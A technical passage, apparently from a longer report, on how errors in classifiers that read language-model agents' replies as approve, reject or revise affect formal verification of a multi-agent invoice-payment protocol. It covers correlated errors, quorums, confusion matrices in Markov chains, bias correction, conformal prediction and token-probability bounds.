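| Independent votes | 0.92% | 1.23% |
| Identical votes | 0.016% | 0.80% |

When votes are independent, shared misreadings make wrong payments only a third more common, because most wrong payments come from split decisions. When votes are identical, there are no split decisions, and shared misreadings make wrong payments fifty times as common. Two copies of one language model are closer to this second case, shown in the bottom row. A designer who tests two copies and assumes their errors are independent would badly underestimate the risk of a wrong payment.

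Most real cases lie between the two columns. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models the reliability of language-model agents with Markov chains, proves an inequality for repeated trials with a common hidden cause, and it applies here too. Let p be the probability of misreading a refusal in a particular wording. If k refusals share that wording and the readings are otherwise independent, then

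probability of misreading all k = average of pᵏ ≥ (average of p)ᵏ

where the average runs over the possible wordings. For example, one refusal in ten might be so polite that the classifier misreads it 20% of the time, while it never misreads the rest. The average error rate is still 2%, but the chance of misreading both replies is 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.4%, ten times the figure for independent errors. For the chance of misreading at least one reply, the inequality points the other way. Shared causes bunch the errors together, so more requests escape them entirely.

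Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using a different classifier for each approver. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. By comparison, fifteen independent voters who are each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

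*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency on larger collections of test results. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. Better classifiers should therefore make fewer mistakes in total, but a second classifier may catch a smaller share of those that remain. Both studies tested models on questions, not on reading approvals, so the percentages don't apply here. The tendency to share errors probably does, since the unanimous translations in Amazon's policy-checking service also failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

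### Quorums

Now let five agents vote, with payment if at least three approve. The error rates stay at 5% and 2%, again independent. A false quorum is a payment with fewer than three real approvals:

| Real approvals | Probability of a false quorum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% |
| 1 | 0.22% |
| 2 | 5.3% |

If none of the five agents approves, the classifier has to misread at least three refusals to produce a false quorum. If two approve, misreading one of the three refusals is usually enough. If each agent approves 60% of requests, 23% of requests end exactly one approval short, and the overall rate of false quorums is 1.24%. That is higher than the 0.92% for two approvers who must both agree, so adding voters doesn't by itself make a system safer.

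The payer could require four labels as a margin for error. With two real approvals, this would reduce the risk from 5.3% to 0.11%. However, the share of requests with exactly three real approvals that go through would also fall, from 86% under the original rule to 3.4%.

What happens in larger groups depends on the kind of property. Take "no agent that refuses is ever labelled approve". If N agents refuse and the classifier misreads each with probability e, independently of the others, the property fails with probability

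1 − (1 − e)^N

If each refusal independently has a probability e of being labelled as an approval, the probability that at least one of N refusals is mislabelled is 1 − (1 − e)^N. For any e above zero, this approaches 1 as N grows. At e = 0.02, it is 18% for ten refusals and 87% for a hundred. This matters where any single approval releases money. If someone sent the same false invoice to a hundred agents that can each approve payment, and all of them refused, the company would probably still pay because at least one refusal had been labelled as an approval.

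A quorum that is a fixed proportion of the group behaves the opposite way. In the next table, 40% of the agents really approve, and payment requires approval from 60%. The last column assumes that all refusals have the same wording and go through one deterministic classifier.

| Agents | At least one refusal misread | False quorum, independent errors | False quorum, shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|
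| 5 | 5.9% | 5.3% | 2% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.47% | 2% |
| 20 | 22% | 0.005% | 2% |
| 100 | 70% | below 10⁻¹⁹ | 2% |

The number of false labels needed for a quorum grows in proportion to the group. Independent errors average out, so the observed share of approve labels settles ever closer to its expected value, which is

0.02 + 0.93a

for a true share of a. At a = 0.4 this is 39%, far below the 60% required, and a large deviation becomes rapidly less likely as the group grows.

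If all hundred agents use the same wording, the larger group no longer reduces the risk. Their messages are in effect one sentence, read once, so the risk stays at 2% for any group size. In the group of five, shared errors are safer than independent ones. They become more dangerous when the quorum has a wide margin, which is when a designer would feel most secure.

Labelling errors can also hide a quorum that a large group has reached. If the quorum is 60% and 61% of the agents really approve, the formula gives an expected share of approve labels of only 58.7%, so the labels would almost always show a large group falling short. The true share has to exceed about 62.4% before the labels reliably show 60%.

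### Proofs for any number of agents

Model checkers can sometimes prove a property for every group size at once, and the method they use affects what happens to labelling errors. If all agents follow the same rules, it usually matters only how many have approved, not which ones. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) describes counter abstraction, in which a state of the model is a list of counters, one for each local state an agent can be in. If each of 100 approvers has either not replied or received one of three labels, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible combinations but only 176,851 possible lists of counts. When an agent approves, the "no reply" counter goes down by one and the "approve" counter goes up by one.

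The counters still have no upper limit if the group can be any size. *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012), which studies algorithms that must tolerate faulty participants, therefore replaces exact counts with a finite set of abstract values. For a quorum of three, the values 0, 1, 2 and "three or more" would preserve the distinction the payer needs.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) adapts the idea to agents that act at random, such as robots searching for food. The problem is undecidable in general, so the procedure sometimes gives no answer. Their longer paper, *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, allows several types of agent. Its model tracks a few agents exactly and, for the rest, records only which local states contain at least one agent.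 Every path in a real system of any size has a counterpart in this model, so an upper limit on a probability in the model also holds for real systems of every size.

This model is too coarse for a quorum, because it does not distinguish two approvals from three. It could express the claim about the hundred agents that can each pay alone, because a single approval is enough there. With perfect labels, "the company never pays an invoice that every agent refuses" is true for any number of agents. With a 2% error rate, the probability of payment when every agent refuses passes 50% at 35 agents and 99% at 228. The only upper limit that holds for any number of agents is 1, which is useless as a guarantee. A proof for all sizes is therefore more sensitive to labelling errors than a proof for one size, and the designer would have to restate it with a maximum number of agents.

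In these models, a designer has to represent shared errors separately. When several agents act in the same step, Lomuscio and Pirovano multiply their individual probabilities, so the agents' actions are independent given the current state. A designer who added a 2% chance of misreading to each agent would therefore get the results in the columns for independent errors. To represent a shared wording, the designer could put it into the environment, with which all agents interact, so that one random draw affects all the readings.

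### Probabilities learned from labels

Besides affecting the payment, labelling errors bias a developer's estimate of B's behaviour from logs. B approves 60% of requests, but in the long run only 57.8% of the labels in the log will be approve. Collecting more data therefore moves the estimate towards 57.8% rather than the true rate.

The sampling bound for learned models doesn't cover this labelling error. The bound requires 18,445 replies to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence. With that many replies, the developer would typically report a range of about 56.8% to 58.8%, which is correctly calculated but too narrow to include the true figure for B. With the 185 replies needed for a margin of ten points, the range would have included it.

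Whether 57.8% is a mistake depends on how the label is used. If a payer acts on the labels, 57.8% is the right figure for predicting what it will do, because it sees the same labels that are in the log. If the label is only descriptive and another agent reads B's actual words, the chain should use 60%.

Labelling errors can bias measured changes much more than totals. Poterba and Summers found this in the monthly US survey that records whether people are employed, unemployed or outside the labour force (*Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics*, 1986). Wrong entries may largely cancel out in the unemployment rate, but a single wrong entry makes a person seem to change status and then change back.

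To measure the errors, they used second interviews, held about a week after the first, that asked some of the same people about the same week. Of those recorded as unemployed in the first interview, 16.1% were recorded as outside the labour force in the second, although their status that week could not have changed. Between consecutive months, 20.9% of the unemployed were recorded as leaving the labour force, so much of that apparent movement was probably error. They estimated that standard measures understated how long unemployment lasts by as much as 80%, but warned that the result depends on their assumptions about how the errors arise.

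Labelling errors can make B's log misleading in the same way. Suppose B approves every invoice from one supplier, but the classifier misses 5% of these approvals. The label then changes between consecutive invoices 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). A Markov chain learned from the log would show B often switching between approving and not approving, although B approved every invoice.

Standard checks of a learned chain might not detect this. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* attaches an interval to each estimated probability and applies two tests. One compares predicted and observed times to success, and the other checks whether the next state depends on more than the current one. On artificial data, the combined check accepted all 30 sets of runs from a true Markov chain and rejected all 15 from a process with a longer memory. But the labels for B's supplier behave like independent draws with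 a 95% chance of approve, which a Markov chain describes perfectly, so both tests should normally accept the chain learned from them. The tests can reveal a labelling error only if it disturbs the patterns they examine.

If the share of bad data is known, the error has a worst-case limit. *Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths* (2025) treats each recorded run as either clean or corrupted. For each state, the absolute errors in the outgoing transition probabilities add up to at most the sampling error of the clean runs plus twice the corrupted share of the data for that state. In the payment example, 3.8% of labels are wrong (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02), so if each run has one label, corruption adds at most 7.6 percentage points to the total error. It actually adds 4.4, because the probability of "approve" is 2.2 points too low and the other probabilities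 together are 2.2 points too high. If each run had twenty labels, more than half the runs would contain an error, and the limit would be too loose to use.

### Correcting the estimate

If the developer knows the error rates, the bias is easy to remove. Let θ be the true share of approvals and p the share of labels that are approve. The sensitivity q₁ is the share of real approvals that get the label, here 0.95, and the specificity q₀ is the share of other replies that don't, here 0.98. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the two kinds of approve label add up to

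p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For B this is (0.578 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.6. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator and was published in 1978 for screening tests. It corrects only the average. The payer still acts on individual labels, so the 0.92% of wrong payments remains.

In practice, someone has to estimate q₁ and q₀ by checking a sample of replies by hand. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the result:

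[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of labels in the log, m₁ the number of hand-checked approvals and m₀ the number of other hand-checked replies. A longer log shrinks only the first term. With 100 checked replies of each kind, the estimate for B has a margin of error of about three percentage points at 95% confidence, even with an unlimited log.

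Whether the correction is usable depends on its denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.93 here. For a classifier that is right only 60% of the time on both kinds of reply, J is 0.2, and the same 200 checks would give a margin of about 35 points. At J = 0, the labels contain no information about the true share, and the formula divides by zero.

When an event is rare, correcting for labelling error can give an impossible negative share, even with a good classifier. If only 1% of the labels in a log are "approve", the corrected share is (0.01 − 0.02) / 0.93, or about −1.1%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checked whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue, estimated specificity for one catalogue from only three hand-labelled examples. Three of the four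 corrected values for that catalogue were negative.

In a worse case, the check never flags a defect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Because the check flagged none, no correction can recover the defect rate from its results alone. The language model that scored the conversations did record many such problems. In a batch of 220, it wrote 114 notes about faulty confirmations or shopping carts, but its scoring scheme had no category for them, and 113 went under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check didn't use those scores anyway. A conditional approval likewise has no category of its own when a formal model's only actions are approve, reject and revise.

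The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same in the hand-checked replies and the log. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having one language model, Gemma 4 31B, grade two others on biology questions. Its J was 0.53 for the answers of Qwen 2.5 and only 0.18 for those of Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw grades wrongly put it 11.5 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 21.8 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

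If A and B run on different language models, error rates measured on A's replies could distort the estimate for B in the same way. Hand-checking a separate sample for each avoids this mistake but doubles the checking. In the biology comparison, though, the formula with separate error rates still gave an interval from 64 points behind to 35 points ahead, too wide to show which was better. With a J as low as 0.18, the company would do better to improve the classifier first.

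## Can the labelling error be measured and built into the model?

A team can measure how often its action map mislabels replies and add those errors to the formal model as random steps. Engineers developed this method for vehicles that steer by camera. In these vehicles, a neural network turns each image into an estimate of the vehicle's position, much as an action map turns each reply into a discrete action.

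### A confusion matrix inside a Markov chain

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. From each camera image, TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it points, and a controller then steers left, right or straight on. For 11,108 test images with known positions, the estimates of the heading were:

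| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. If the aircraft points straight ahead, TaxiNet outputs "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035, or 67.5%, and "left" with probability 30.4%. In the formal model, these random readings replace both the camera and the network. The model's size depends on the number of symbols (five positions and three headings), not on the network's size, which also makes the method attractive for language models. PRISM checked 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

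The model covers the closed loop, in which each reading influences where the aircraft goes next. If an aircraft starts on the line and points straight ahead, there is a 26% chance (0.842 × 0.304) that TaxiNet gets the position right but reports that the aircraft points left. The controller then turns right, which puts the aircraft to the right of the line, pointing right. From there, there is a 3.6% chance (0.339 × 0.107) that TaxiNet reports that the aircraft is on the line and points left. The controller turns right again, and the aircraft exceeds the permitted angle of 35 degrees. This path has a probability of about 0.9%, and PRISM adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in a failure. The overall heading accuracy of 70% does not show which combinations of errors are dangerous.

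Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects images TaxiNet is likely to get wrong, much as an action map can return ⊥. It passed 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy on these was 76%. After a rejection the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it stops. The model gives every image the same 82.1% chance of passing, but by their own counts 94.8% passed when the aircraft pointed left and 78.7% when it pointed straight ahead. The model also treats repeated attempts as independent, although glare that spoils one image would probably spoil the next, and an approver that hedges once would probably hedge again.

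### Separate conditions and margins of error

The method assumes that the test images are independent samples from the same distribution the aircraft will meet in use. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that this matters a great deal. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% in bright images and 53.87% in dark ones. They built a confusion matrix for each condition and computed the worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps, for an aircraft at least 90% likely to start on the line and pointing straight ahead:

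| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. When nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance, Watson and colleagues use a general bound. They look for a set of starting distributions from which any period, bright or dark, fails with probability at most ε. A period that doesn't fail must also end in a distribution from the same set. The probability of a failure within k periods, in any order, is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. The same formula limits the difference between two similar Markov chains.

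Finite samples cause another error. TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 images of aircraft pointing left as "right", but the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for their results, but they ignored every transition with a count of zero, and the calculation couldn't get beyond four steps in two hours.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each estimated probability with an interval, and the model checker uses the worst values in the intervals. In the paper's example, a car must brake for an obstacle. The paper divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and computes, for each bin, an interval for the probability that the network detects the obstacle. With |S| bins, each interval has confidence 1 − α/|S|, so the chance that at least one interval is wrong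 is at most α.

They then widen the intervals to account for variation in detection within each bin, which they estimate by fitting a logistic curve to the data. If the curve doesn't underestimate this variation and the model of the car's movement is conservative, the true probability of safety lies in the computed range with the stated confidence.

In the driving simulator CARLA, the car crashed in 330 of 500 test runs. The range from the full method contained the true probability for every bin width tested. Models with single numbers instead of intervals never contained it, and intervals without the widening worked only for narrow bins. This is strong evidence for using intervals, although the ones used here may be too narrow because they came from 181,000 images taken in only 500 runs, and consecutive images from one run are hardly independent.

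Conservative models can also guarantee much less than the system achieves. The statistically sound models of Peper and colleagues guarantee, with confidence 1 − α in the data, that the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. In their test with a simulated agent that steers towards a target, the guaranteed probability was 58%, but the agent succeeded in all 4,000 runs. Their published algorithm computes intervals only for readings that occur in the sample. For a payment system, a designer would have to add the missing readings, because they may well include a false "approve".

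### The same steps for text

In the payment system, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Collect replies from every protocol state in which an approver can answer, with the same language models, prompts and settings as in the live system.
2. Have people label the replies by the company's rule, without seeing what the action map returned.
3. Run the action map on the same replies and count how often each true action receives each label, including ⊥.
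4. Turn the counts into intervals.
5. Insert a "read as" step after each reply in the formal model.
6. Run the model checker again and ask for the highest probability of a payment without two real approvals.

For a refusal, the new step might look like this:

```
B refuses
   --read as approve-->        probability between 0 and 0.01
   --read as anything else-->  probability between 0.99 and 1
```

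The 0.01 could come from a test on 300 refusals, none of which the action map read as "approve". If the true error rate is e, the probability of seeing no errors is (1 − e)³⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once e exceeds

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

so the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1%. A handy approximation for a test without errors is 3 divided by the number of replies.

The old model recorded only labels, and the new one must also record what the approvers meant. For this property, it only needs to record whether each reply really approves and whether its label is "approve". Each approver has either not replied (one condition), sent a reply that is still unread and either approves or doesn't (two conditions), or sent a reply that has been labelled (four conditions, one for each combination of meaning and label). These seven conditions give 49 combinations for two approvers. Two paid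 states, one with two real approvals and one without, bring the total to 51.

The model checker can leave the approvers' choices open. A payment without two real approvals requires the action map to misread at least one refusal, so if it misreads 1% of refusals, the probability of such a payment is at most 1% per request. This limit holds whatever the approvers decide, even if misreadings tend to occur together. If each approver independently approves 60% of requests, as assumed earlier, and the action map misses 5% of approvals, the probability is 0.46%. The limit is roughly twice that, but calculating it doesn't require a forecast of the approvers' behaviour. If B can refuse in up to three rounds, the limit rises to 3%.

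A model with many intervals needs more data. For eight intervals to all be correct with 95% confidence, each needs 99.4% confidence, which raises the upper limit for 300 refusals from 1.0% to 1.7%.

Rare actions are a bigger problem. The sample might contain only 12 conditional approvals. Even if the action map misread none of them, the upper limit on its error rate for conditional approvals would be 22%. If a model checker is allowed to choose B's replies, it will choose a conditional approval every time and report 22% for the whole system. The team could write more conditional approvals for the test, but these may be easier or harder to read than B's own.

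### Sets that contain the right action

If the action map returns sets of possible actions, conformal prediction is a method for choosing the sets so that they contain the right action with a chosen probability. It needs a classifier that gives each action a probability, and a sample of hand-labelled replies that played no part in training the classifier. The score of a labelled reply is

score = 1 − (probability that the classifier gave to the right action)

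With 99 labelled replies and a target of 95%, the method sorts the scores and takes the 95th smallest as its cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the set for a new reply contains every action with a probability of at least 0.15. For the reply "Approved, but split it over two invoices and correct the date", if the classifier gives probabilities of 0.60 for approve, 0.35 for revise and 0.05 for reject, the set is {approve, revise}.

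The guarantee holds if the new reply comes from the same source as the other 99, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The set contains the right action if that score is among the lowest 95, and the chance of this is at least 95%. The guarantee also holds for a bad classifier, but the sets are larger. A target of 99.9% needs at least 999 labelled replies, because with fewer the method has to include every action.

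KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023, uses these sets to decide when to ask a person for help. If the set contains a single action, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks. If conditional approvals have their own symbol, a payer following the cautious rule for sets would make a wrong payment only if a set left out the right action.

The 95% is an average over all replies. If conditional approvals make up 5% of them, the sets could be wrong for every conditional approval and still meet the target by being right for all other replies. A designer can prevent this by computing a separate cut-off from the labelled replies for each true action, but this brings back the problem of rare actions.

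Coverage also falls over a run. With two approvers and three rounds, a request can involve six replies. If each set contains the right action 95% of the time, the probability that all six do is 74% if the errors are independent and could be as low as 70% if they are not. One remedy is to raise the coverage for each reply to 99.2%, which requires at least 119 labelled replies and produces larger sets. Another is to calibrate on whole conversations. Each conversation gets the worst score among its replies, and the resulting cut-off produces sets that contain the right action for every reply in a new conversation with a probability of 95%. KnowNo does this for multi-step plans.

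If the model checker finds that the property holds for every action in the sets, the property also holds for the real conversation with at least the chosen probability. But the labelled conversations must come from the same protocol. Once the payer starts asking about unclear replies, conversations take a different course, and the team has to calibrate again.

### Bounds from token probabilities

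All these methods rely on samples of replies. Software with access to a language model's token probabilities can compute limits on the model's behaviour directly. *BEAVER* does this by building a tree of partial replies. At each step, it takes the most probable partial reply, runs the language model once to get the probabilities of all next tokens, and adds the extended replies to the tree. When a reply is complete, a program checks whether it has the property in question.

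For approver B, the checking program could be the action map itself. Suppose finished replies labelled "approve" have a total probability of 55%, finished replies with other labels 35%, and unfinished texts 10%. The probability that B's reply is labelled "approve" is then between 55% and 65%. These bounds are certain, unlike those of a confidence interval, and they hold no matter when the software stops. Running more steps can only narrow the range.

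The experiments used five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and took about two minutes per prompt. The longest replies had 32 tokens, about one long sentence. Even so, many results were inconclusive. On a test of whether models write insecure code, it remained unclear for 143 of 300 prompts whether Qwen3-4B's probability of giving an acceptable reply reached 90%.

To cover more than one prompt, *BEAVER* draws prompts at random and computes a confidence interval for the share that fail. A company could do this with 300 past invoices. For language models that reason before they answer, the software samples the reasoning and computes bounds only for the answer. In the code test, the reasoning sometimes contained a safe draft, but the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of those cases for one model and 49% for another. Similarly, a payer that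 took B's vote from its reasoning could record a different vote from the one in B's final answer.

In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) build a Markov chain whose states are partial texts. For each text, they keep only the most probable next tokens, up to a chosen total probability or a maximum number of tokens. They assign the remaining probability to an end state and check the chain with Storm. In one test, Mistral 7B continued "The player won because" by five tokens. The chain had 255,085 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. The computed probability of a text that leaned towards male terms was 3.65%.

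This figure is only a lower limit. The target was to keep 80% of the probability at each step, so after five steps the chain may cover as little as a third of it (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the end state doesn't show what the rest contains. *BEAVER*'s pair of limits is more informative because it shows how much remains unexplored. Gross and colleagues also found that replacing "player" with a near-synonym such as "athlete" or "contestant" could change the result considerably. Slightly different wording in an invoice could likewise change the probability that B approves it.

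Neither method works if B's model hides its token probabilities, which is likely if B belongs to another company. Both also handle a reply's form better than its meaning. If the action map wrongly labels "Approved once legal signs off" as "approve", *BEAVER* will count that sentence towards "approve". One of its tests uses a learned classifier to detect toxic text, so the bounds apply to the classifier's output. These methods can therefore replace sampling B's replies, but not labelling them by hand. They could make the labelling more efficient, since people could start with the most probable replies to a given invoice.

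### Deciding how much error to accept

Testing cannot show that an action map never errs, so the company has to decide what error rate it can accept. Salva and Taguelmimt's *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* proposes a way to do this for software tests written in English. Language-model agents click through a website and judge statements such as "Assert that the page has links". A test is unsound if it can fail a correct website. Since language models can always misjudge something, the paper defines a weaker standard, under which a test may fail a correct website only in rare circumstances.

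They take their threshold from industrial quality control and require agents to get at least 93.32% of steps right. Of eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, only Llama 3.3 70B met it on every kind of step. Their formal condition limits the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The accuracy threshold is still necessary, because the standard deviation is zero for an agent that always fails as well as for one that always succeeds.

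The threshold applies to single steps. If ten independent steps each succeed 93.32% of the time, all ten succeed only about half the time. Salva and Taguelmimt also set a limit on wrong failures but not on wrong approvals, which matter most to a payer.

It is better to set an acceptable error rate for the whole payment first, then work out how accurate the labelling must be. If the company accepts a wrong payment on at most one request in 1,000 and each approver answers once, the open model requires a false-approval rate of at most 0.1%. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 refusals with no misreadings, or about 4,700 with one. Testing that many is expensive, but perhaps not for a company that handles large invoices.

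### Where replies differ from images

The most obvious difference is how quickly the source can change. Taxiways look much the same from year to year, while a provider can replace B's language model overnight, and a new prompt can change how B phrases its refusals. To check for such changes, Peper and colleagues start by treating all values of the new error rates as equally likely, update them with a new sample, and compute the probability that the rates still lie within the old intervals.

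If a new sample of 300 refusals contains no misreadings, the probability that the old limit of 1% still holds is 95%. With three misreadings it falls to 36%, and the team should then measure everything again. In the test with the steering agent, the method gave scores of 0.65 to 0.78 for four unchanged environments and 0 for ten changed ones. But those changes were drastic enough to cut the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50% or less. The score was also the median over all states, so almost half of them could fit badly without affecting it. In a payment system, one badly read state can lose money, so the lowest score of any state would be a safer measure.

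Errors can also depend on the conversation. B's first refusal may be explicit, while its third may just be "still no". Separate samples for each round help, but replies in the same round also differ, for example in politeness. Splitting the sample further leaves less evidence for each part. If the action map misreads none of the 300 refusals and 60 of them are polite, the upper limit on the error rate is 4.9% for polite refusals and 1.2% for the other 240.

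Cleaveland and colleagues face the same trade-off with their bins, but they can fit a curve because detection changes gradually with distance. Replies have no such scale, because a few added words can reverse what the payer should do. Ten refusals from one conversation are also weaker evidence than ten from separate conversations, so a cautious team would use only one reply from each conversation.

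Instruments can measure an aircraft's true heading, but people have to judge what a reply means. Because they sometimes disagree, the team should repeat the calculation with each person's labels and use the worst result. A labeller based on a language model can also be inconsistent. Salva and Taguelmimt found that some models took "present 4 times" to mean exactly four times and others at least four, and that the same model could switch between runs. If the action map contains a language model, the team should run it several times on each reply during the test.

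Finally, senders may adapt their wording to the classifier, in which case error rates measured on earlier replies no longer apply.
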